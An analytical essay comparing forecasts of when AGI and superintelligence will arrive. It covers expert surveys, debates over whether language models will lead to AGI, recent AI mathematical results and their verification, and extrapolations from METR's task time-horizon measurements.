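The median date was 2047 for every task and 2116, 69 years later, for every occupation. If the definitions mean what they appear to mean, these answers are inconsistent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task could do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be no later. Neither definition depends on whether employers would use the machines, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, though some respondents may have had it in mind anyway. Perhaps people picture a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation" and something small enough to automate when they read "task".

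The two forecasts are much closer at their early ends. Respondents gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. The wording matters most for the middle and late parts of the forecasts, where people have the least evidence.

The occupation date is also less stable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the median for occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The same researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website or fine-tune an LLM (train an existing model further for a particular purpose). Those predictions look reasonable today. People seem to forecast better when they can picture what they are forecasting, which is one reason not to rely much on the 2116 date.

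The Forecasting Research Institute's dates need a different correction. Its experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The famous 2050 is the median if that happens. So the unconditional chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or about 40%.

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens some time after 2050. Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not therefore overstates the panel's confidence. The calculation is rough because it multiplies the median answers to two questions, and the people who gave the median answer to one may not have given the median answer to the other.

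Differences in definition could account for some years of the gap between this panel and the AI Futures Project, but most of it is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The panel's bar is lower in one respect, because its AI must beat nine in ten professionals, whereas TED-AI must beat the best human experts. But the Institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, while TED-AI's covers virtually all of them, so a single profession where AI fell short would delay the Institute's date. Most of the panel must also agree that the bar has been met. These differences can't plausibly explain why the panel gives a 40% chance by 2050 while Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance before 2028.

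### A short wait for AGI and a long wait for its effects

Definitions can also hide a disagreement. Two people may both say that AGI is three years away when one expects the end of the human era and the other expects better software. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that many people who don't worry much about catastrophe now expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

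They disagree about takeoff speed, the time it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence. AGI and superintelligence are both hard to define precisely, so Cotra measures takeoff by its results. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years' worth of progress, at the average rate of the last twenty years, those fields would make in each calendar year.

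On the fast view, AI improves itself to far beyond human ability within months, while physical technology barely changes. Then, in months or less, it produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs machines that can also build the chips, factories and everything else AI depends on, so progress is more gradual, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of catastrophe expect neither, and instead think automated science might speed research up modestly or might only keep it from slowing down.

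So agreement on a date for AGI may mean very little. Cotra adds that people who forecast AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it than everyone else does. If a strong coding assistant counts as AGI, then AGI arrives early and the wait for superintelligence seems long. Altman's singularity of July 2026 is an example of an early date based on a loose milestone. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is a much bolder claim, if he holds himself to the Einstein test.

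People who think AI can't speed up its own development usually expect AGI later too, so the wait for AGI and the wait from AGI to superintelligence aren't independent. Cotra keeps 2028 fixed in her comparison only for simplicity.

### Should a forecast be short, long or broad?

Ord thinks it is a mistake to argue about whether timelines are short or long, and that most people should spread their estimates over a wide range of years. One of his reasons is that well-informed people disagree so much. Someone who is confident in a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people who disagree understand the question better.

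His other reason is that the experts' own forecasts are already broad. When Forethought published the essay in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord divides this forecast up by American presidential terms:

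| When it arrives | Kokotajlo's chance, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later or never | 24% |

A politician told "four years" would probably take it to mean "between three and five" and plan for the next term. Nearly two-thirds of the forecast's probability lies outside that range. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" would be a better summary for most listeners, although he admits that it understates how informative the forecast is.

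Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with a 10% chance that it comes within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. On these numbers, AI could transform the world within a few years, but ten to twenty years is more likely. Ord suspects that much of the public argument consists of people emphasising one of these points as if it contradicted the other.

He doesn't think uncertainty excuses picking whichever date is convenient. He imagines a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also find it credible that it won't.

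Ord's forecast is about when AI will change civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. The usual complaint is that nobody could tell when the forecast had come true. One reader objected that these milestones could be years apart and that people would argue for years over whether AI "could" take over. Ord conceded that his examples are vague but said he knew of no precise definition that would help him estimate how long people have left to prepare. For the milestone based on 99% of remote jobs, he pointed out, forecasters struggle with the last one per cent, such as work that the law may reserve for a human, and then still have to guess how the milestone relates to what they care about.

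This is a decent answer for somebody planning a career, but it is less useful for comparing forecasts, because some of the width of Ord's distribution may come from uncertainty about which event he is forecasting rather than about how fast AI will improve.

His argument from disagreement also has a weakness, because it works best if the experts are equally good at forecasting. Another reader, who gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, said that considering other experts' views made little difference to those estimates.

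Forecasts have shifted since the essay appeared. Kokotajlo has gone from about 28% by January 2029 to over 50%. Erdil's 20% before 2029 is about double what Ord gave for roughly the same date, which leaves the well-known believer in long timelines sounding more urgent than the advocate of broad ones. (Their milestones differ, of course.)

### Who has been forecasting too early, and who too late?

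The dates at the top of the table may just be salesmanship. The heads of AI companies need investors to pay for enormous data centres, and the imminent arrival of a machine that can do everyone's job would be a strong reason to pay. Musk's claim about 2025 fits this explanation well. Hassabis has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, though that motive is political, not commercial.

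The rest of the evidence fits a financial explanation less well. If money explained the dates, people with no company to promote should name later ones. Kokotajlo gave 2027 while he worked at OpenAI and gives it again now that he has left. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, and his median is 2040. Hassabis put AGI three to five years away in early 2025 but five to ten years away by that December, which would be odd if he were using his forecasts to promote his company against its competitors. The belief may also come before the job, since someone who thinks AGI is near has more reason to start an AI company.

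Some of what company heads now ask for would cost them money. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman wants limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people, and that OpenAI says pausing the training of its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost". Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* notes that Amodei has published a five-part proposal for AI legislation. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises it, and large companies can often live with rules that hurt smaller rivals. Motives won't settle whose forecasts to trust, so it makes more sense to look at whose past forecasts have been right.

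Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the last year and a half. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and includes his own forecasts, which predicted faster progress than most on both of the benchmarks below.

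| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's task time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
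| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to validate the result. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted this, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

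Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often forecast midway between it and the older, slower trend. He also misjudged how scores rise. On the kind of curve these tests tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the same step to take a score from 10% to only 12% will be far too low.

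Both mistakes were about test results, and a date for AGI depends on more than those. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. A panel could greatly underestimate scores on FrontierMath and still be right that AI won't outdo professionals in every desk job for decades. Still, most of the misses underestimated progress, and the Institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating it. That is a reason to treat the panel's 2050 date as too late, though it doesn't show by how much.

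Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to eighteen. Applying this to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years gives a range of two to nine years, which would put AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. But the rule is based on claims about the next few months, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer forecasts.

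## Are near-term forecasts bets on today's language models?

Most forecasters who explain in detail why they expect superintelligence by a near date, such as 2030, think LLMs will get good enough at AI research to help find whatever comes after them. This section calls those forecasts indirect. Some people have argued roughly that a bigger chatbot will outthink everyone, which is a direct forecast. A few expect people to find a new method soon, however far LLMs get, and theirs are new-method forecasts.

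If LLMs stopped improving tomorrow, a direct forecast would be wrong and a new-method forecast would hardly change. An indirect forecast could still be right, but only if LLMs were already good enough at AI research.

### Three routes to a near date

Abram Demski, who has long worked on AI safety, gave the plainest version of the direct argument and then conceded that it didn't work. This was in Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate between the two. Demski put GPT-1's writing in 2018 at elementary-school level, GPT-4 in 2023 at about undergraduate level in every subject, and Claude 3 Opus in 2024 at graduate level. He argued that if this trend continued, models would soon pass the best humans, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right at human level.

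Benson-Tilsen answered that it wouldn't be a coincidence. The models learn from text that people wrote, so the useful material would run out at human level. Demski agreed that this invalidated the argument as he had put it.

Demski still thought models could get past that limit, because developers had already raised it twice. A model trained only to predict text can at best match what people write in bulk. OpenAI added training on human ratings with ChatGPT in 2022, which helps because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. It added training on problems with checkable answers with its reasoning models in 2024, so nobody has to judge the result. Demski expects more changes of this sort. His forecast therefore depends on developers' ability to change their methods, and only partly on the methods they have now.

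*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the best-known indirect forecast. It starts with scaling, as a fictional company trains a model with 200 times the compute of GPT-4. In the story's 2027, thousands of copies of a later model do AI research and help invent a better kind of memory and a more efficient way of learning from hard problems. So the scenario doesn't depend on today's methods being enough for superintelligence. Demski says it strengthened his belief in short timelines by showing that LLMs only have to keep improving at the skills that matter for AI research, and their other skills can catch up later.

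Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, is closer to the new-method view. He said on Patel's podcast in November 2025 that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people do, and that the field was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling. He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in five to twenty years. Only the start of that range counts as near-term. A date like this is hard to check because it depends on a discovery that nobody has made, so there is no trend to measure it against.

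The indirect kind is the most common among the forecasts examined here. The AI Futures Project, Demski and (since November) Patel all rely mainly on it, while Sutskever's is the only clear example of the new-method kind. Altman and Musk mostly give dates without saying which route they expect. This is a reading of a small sample that leans towards people who like to argue in public, so a survey of everyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 might give a different result.

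An indirect forecast is still a bet on LLMs, but a narrower one. It requires the models to become excellent at AI research, though they can stay bad at many other jobs until then. It can also fail in an extra way, because even very good AI researchers might not find a better method in time.

### What LLMs may lack

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that making LLMs bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). He favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. Taken literally, his remark doesn't rule out that an LLM could help someone build such a system.

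One of the missing abilities is learning on the job. Developers train a model and then largely freeze it, so what it works out during one task is lost afterward unless someone saves it in notes. A new employee might be little use in the first week but very good after six months, because people remember corrections and learn what their boss wants. An LLM can read a long list of instructions, but this is a poor substitute for six months of practice.

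Learning from few examples is a related problem. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that knowing a lot can hide a lack of intelligence. He designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples. LLMs did badly on them for years. Then OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on the first version in December 2024, which Chollet accepted as a real advance. He has since co-founded Ndea, a company that combines neural networks with a search for short programs that explain the examples.

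Demski stopped thinking of the need for data as a fundamental limit after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. With some design changes and more passes over the same text, these models reached the level of GPT-2, which shows that the need for data isn't fixed. The result is still modest, because on Demski's scale GPT-2 wrote like a middle-school pupil.

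Benson-Tilsen cares most about original ideas. A child, he says, mostly works out what a chair is before learning the word for it, whereas an LLM takes the concept from people who already have it. He thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas of this basic kind. Evolution found them through an enormous search with very rich feedback, and human researchers have found only a few. As evidence, he says that a person who knew everything an LLM knows could do far more with it, because that person would connect the pieces.

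He also complains that believers in short timelines skip a step. They see models keep succeeding at new tasks and conclude that models will soon succeed at truly novel ones. But the tasks so far may have been new to the models but not to humans, and he keeps asking people what justifies that conclusion. He argues only that AGI isn't extremely likely within ten years, while by his account Demski gives about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029.

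Someone watching their live debate compared it to whack-a-mole, because Benson-Tilsen names a weakness, Demski suggests a fix, and there will always be another weakness that no one has thought of. Demski replied that developers can fail repeatedly. A failed experiment takes time and money, and then they try again, perhaps with an LLM now working on the fix. This is a good reason to expect the problems to be solved eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect it by 2029, since the date depends heavily on how many problems there are.

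Demski says his median date for superintelligence is decades away when he has been talking to Benson-Tilsen and a few years away when he has been talking to Kokotajlo.

### What three-quarters of AI researchers doubted

People who doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey, published in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a company research lab.

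The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they could choose which topics to answer. Only a little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. AAAI warned that the second group was self-selected.

The question also covered all current approaches, though people quote it as being about LLMs. Its phrase "scaling up" is vague, so respondents could disagree about whether training a model by reinforcement learning on maths problems scales up the current approach or is a new one. Someone who thought it was new could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI from something most people would call an LLM.

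Many of the respondents probably wanted a mixture of symbolic and other methods. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. An LLM that writes proofs for a logical checker is arguably already such a mixture.

Above all, the survey doesn't test the indirect forecast, because it didn't ask whether current AI could help to find its own replacement. Suppose a respondent gives scaling alone a 10% chance of producing AGI. If it doesn't, the respondent thinks there's a 50% chance that LLMs will nonetheless automate AI research, and a 60% chance that the automated researchers would then find a method that works. The overall chance of AGI by one of these two routes is

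0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.37, or 37%.

So a person can tick "very unlikely" and still think there is more than a one-third chance that LLMs lead to AGI. The survey is decent evidence that researchers rejected the direct forecast in early 2025, but it doesn't test the more common kind.

### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel has moved from a longer-term forecast to a near-term one. For a year and a half, he was one of the best-known people arguing that LLMs were much less useful than they looked because they learned poorly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected it by 2030 and thought it plausible in 2027.

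Patel changed his mind about whether LLMs' weakness at learning would delay AI research, but he didn't decide that they had learned to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor.

His argument starts with how quickly models improved at mathematics. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved a Millennium Prize problem, which by Patel's account took its system 88 hours. He thinks the models did this by combining great persistence with a superhuman ability to connect ideas from different areas. Two years ago he asked Amodei why LLMs never made discoveries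 by connecting the many things they knew, and now they do, at least where a computer can check the answer.

He then argues that this skill is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and they care about most conjectures only because working on them may lead to a useful theory. AI companies want a training method that works, so they would be delighted if a model tried thousands of small changes and found twenty that helped, even if no one could explain why.

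He then has to show that AI research, like a proof, gives a clear signal of success. One measure is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which developers already use to judge the first stage of training. He also suggests how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether one that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. (That is Hassabis's test with two fewer centuries of physics to read.)

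The last step is from narrow progress to general progress. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to work for writing and images too. Developers first got reasoning models working on school maths and simple code. Patel expects that if AI researchers find better learning methods, the benefits will spread in the same way. He imagines a year with as much progress as between GPT-3 and GPT-6, after which the weaknesses he used to write about would be gone.

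Cindy Wu, a reader, objected that the hard part is choosing the measure, because somebody has to turn a vague ability into a number that a model can't raise by cheating. She thinks this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered partly with an experiment he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training data from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years, and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and generate more. If so, AI that is good at machine learning could improve data without experts from every other field.

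This answers less than half of Wu's objection. The experiment concerned learning to predict text, where everyone agrees on the measure. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model is becoming a better video editor over six months, the sort of ability Patel long said models lacked. His video-game test comes closest, but a company could do well on it by training on ten thousand games, without solving the general problem.

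### Ord on proof and questions

Patel also quotes Toby Ord, who had already questioned what progress in mathematics means. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, dated 23 August 2026, Ord points out that machines have been taking over mathematics for a century. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on calculation, and nobody misses it. Software later took over most of the rearranging of formulas. AI is now starting to take over proof, but Ord thinks the most important work is asking good questions and opening up new fields.

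He argues that nobody can find the good questions by trying them all. More mathematical statements fit on one line of text than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that settled each one in a microsecond still wouldn't reach most of the interesting ones before the stars burnt out. Human mathematicians somehow go almost straight to the few that matter. There's no good test of this skill, so there's no obvious way to train a model in it.

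Ord even puts a rough number on the value of a question. A yes/no question contains all the information in its answer except for one bit. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, whoever asked whether it was true supplied 199 of them. (This counts information, not effort. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and the missing bit took 167 years.)

New fields are rarer still. Ord says that someone could have explained the key ideas of higher-dimensional and curved geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them. He says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI will create new fields, and that it may come to do this too, perhaps quickly.

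Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask deep questions, so it can evidently achieve a great deal despite that limitation. He adds that deep learning hasn't needed much new theory in the last fifteen years. One of his examples comes from Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because its components already existed. An AI that tirelessly read everything might have put them together.

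It's a good example, but it relies on hindsight. Anyone can see which pieces to combine once they know which combination worked, and in 2015 there were thousands of others to try. AI researchers have Ord's problem too. They can think of far more experiments than they have chips to run, which is why forecasters emphasize research taste so much. Companies do have a big advantage over mathematicians, because an experiment with a mediocre idea can still yield a small, useful gain.

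So Patel's argument seems strongest for improving the methods companies already have. It's weaker if fixing LLMs' poor learning takes an idea like curved geometry, which is simple in hindsight but far from anything people are trying. Nobody knows whether better versions of current methods will be enough or such an idea is needed. How strong the research loop would be in either case is a separate question.

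### Which of the mathematical results have people checked?

Patel's argument relies on the mathematics being right and on AI having done most of it. By May 2026, an OpenAI model had already provided strong evidence of AI's ability at proof by disproving a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kucharski, in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a human had written it. The autumn's claims were much bigger, and outsiders have checked some far more thoroughly than others.

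| Result | Date in 2026 | Checking by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid equations can break down when an outside force acts (OpenAI) | 8 September | OpenAI published a computer-checkable proof; the prize institute called the problem "apparently" settled |
| 372 groups of results, in 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Many have computer-checkable proofs, but not all |
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude) | 20 November | Outside specialists certified it |
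| Fluid equations can break down with no outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | Nobody can check it fully until the authors release a missing data file |

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out, has had the most thorough checking. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. The two obvious remaining risks are that the code proves a slightly different statement or that the kernel has a bug.

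The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) deals with both. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had already vetted that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, did his own check and found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms and no extra assumptions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

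The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, still listed this problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. The listing isn't a sign that anyone has found a mistake.

OpenAI's September result is probably right too, but less checking of it has been published. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium problem asks whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, both in writing and in Lean. The proof needs an outside force to push the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute's wording of the problem allows this. The institute said its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Alpöge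 and Buckmaster's November paper claims to prove the harder version, with no outside force, and would be the more satisfying answer if it is correct.

The October release is better evidence of range than of reliability. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt, using on average as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The September proof, by contrast, took about 10,000 agents. A model can fail on most of a list like that and still be extremely useful, provided someone can tell the successes from the failures. In mathematics, Lean can do that cheaply, but in AI research the equivalent is often a training run, which is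 slower and far more expensive.

In the Riemann case, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, he wrote, "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that he doesn't yet fully understand the result. This division of labour, with a person picking the direction and a machine doing the proving, fits Ord's account quite well. There is a dispute over whether AI reached September's result by itself. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's system had drawn on his and Alpöge's unpublished drafts, which OpenAI denies.

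Humans, not AI, posed the questions behind all the headline results. The Clay Mathematics Institute published its list of problems in 2000, and the Riemann hypothesis is far older. So for Ord's purposes, even a certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes rather little.

It changes a lot for Demski's objection. In 2025 he reported that when he asked LLMs to prove something new, they usually produced an argument with a basic error hidden in it, and that in newer versions the errors only became harder to spot. Anyone who doubted, on evidence like that, that LLMs could get past textbook exercises should now drop that doubt. The stronger doubts, about original questions and learning on the job, remain.

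The reaction to the Riemann proof also supports one step in Patel's argument. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, and others complained that they had wanted to know *why* the hypothesis was true. An AI company that found a way to train models twice as efficiently would use it even if no one could explain why it worked, though its safety researchers might object.

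### Do later forecasts assume that LLMs will fail?

Some longer forecasts rest on doubts about today's language models. Benson-Tilsen expects a long wait because he thinks LLMs lack ideas that nobody has had yet. Karpathy estimated about a decade because he thought researchers would need that long to fix things LLM agents still did badly, such as continual learning, but he expected them to succeed. Marcus goes further and regards LLMs as the wrong foundation.

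Ord's view of LLMs is harder to determine. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. Someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will set one off can still expect LLMs to keep improving for years.

Erdil does more or less hold that view. He expects striking progress from AI next year, and his date of 2040 rests on economic bottlenecks. Better AI needs more chips and more experiments, and automating the economy needs machines, factories and experience in many kinds of work, none of which even a clever program can produce quickly.

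These forecasters should therefore change their minds in response to different news. If a company announced next spring that its model could learn a job over six months as well as a person does, Benson-Tilsen and Karpathy would lose much of their reason for expecting a long wait. Erdil could keep his date unless the model also made AI research much faster without more chips. A failure to fix continual learning by 2030 would count against Patel's forecast far more than it would support Erdil's, which doesn't depend on LLMs being bad at continual learning.

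## How can the same measured trends point to both 2028 and 2035?

Forecasters who disagree by a decade often start from the same chart, METR's plot of the length of tasks that AI can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called the underlying tests the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Forecasters can accept the same data and still get dates seven years apart, because the data don't determine how fast the line will rise from here or how long a task AI must complete to count as superintelligent.

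### What METR measures

METR's tasks are mostly in software. Models usually succeed at those that a human expert could finish quickly and fail at the longer ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% task time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes finding the 80% horizon the same way, and the 80% horizon is always shorter.

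A task time horizon of 16 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that would take a human expert 16 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two days.

| Model | Date | 50% task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
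| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week, on newer tasks |

The first four values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks. In March it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the task length grew about 270-fold in three years, doubling every 4.4 months.

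The later values are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR warned that the tasks it had at the time couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

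On 20 November, METR published results on a longer set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks should make measurements above 16 hours more meaningful, but METR still had to estimate how long some of the tasks would take people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

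### From 16 hours to a work-year

Extending the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

Suppose 16 hours is right for March 2026 and the target is a task of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The target is 125 times longer, which is about 7 doublings. AI reaches it in mid-2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in spring 2030 if each takes seven.

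A project of 100 work-years, such as 20 people working for five years, is 13.6 doublings away, which gives autumn 2030 or early 2034. Requiring AI to succeed 80% of the time adds 2.4 doublings, because Mythos Preview's time horizon at that success rate was only about 3.1 hours.

| Success rate | Target | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One work-year | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
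| 50% | 100 work-years | 13.6 | Autumn 2030 | Early 2034 |
| 80% | One work-year | 9.3 | Spring 2029 | Summer 2031 |
| 80% | 100 work-years | 16.0 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2035 |

The table shows how much the answer depends on a few choices, and none of these dates is a forecast. The choice of target is a judgement that measurement can't settle, since even a model that could do 100 work-years of software development might be a poor negotiator.

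METR's November result barely changes the projected dates. Starting from a 40-hour time horizon in September 2026, AI reaches a horizon of one work-year in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or around the end of 2029 if it doubles every seven. Measurement error matters more, because the two ends of the Opus 4.6 interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 15 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one.

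### How long is long enough?

A forecaster interested in automating AI research might set the target at tasks of one work-year, since most research projects are shorter than that and AI could complete longer ones by chaining projects together. Someone who thinks METR's tasks are much tidier than real ones might choose 100 work-years as a safety margin. The longer target would also suit someone who thinks superintelligence has to do what only large organisations can do now.

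Other forecasters think the target hardly matters because the doublings will speed up. Todd describes the argument in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026). Long tasks require planning and the ability to notice and fix mistakes. Once AI has learned to do this for tasks that take several weeks, it should also be able to manage tasks that take several months, so each doubling should be easier than the last.

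Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time. The 13.6 doublings to 100 work-years then take about 30 months, not 54, and the date moves from autumn 2030 to autumn 2028. Stranger still, the times add up to a finite total:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months

So AI would be able to do tasks of any length at all by mid-2029. (Nobody should take this literally, but it shows why forecasters who build in even a modest speed-up get much earlier dates.)

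One of Todd's readers came to doubt the argument because a junior programmer who can build a major feature over several weeks can't necessarily lead a million-line project for years. People seem to need different skills for the longer job, and those skills take years to acquire. This is a fair objection to assuming that the speed-up must happen. But it could still happen, since AI companies can train a model on far more projects than any junior programmer will ever see.

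### Which years to fit

The doubling time depends heavily on which years go into the fit. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. Five months later, METR's estimates were 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days over the whole series. At 89 days per doubling, the work-year in the table would arrive before the end of 2027.

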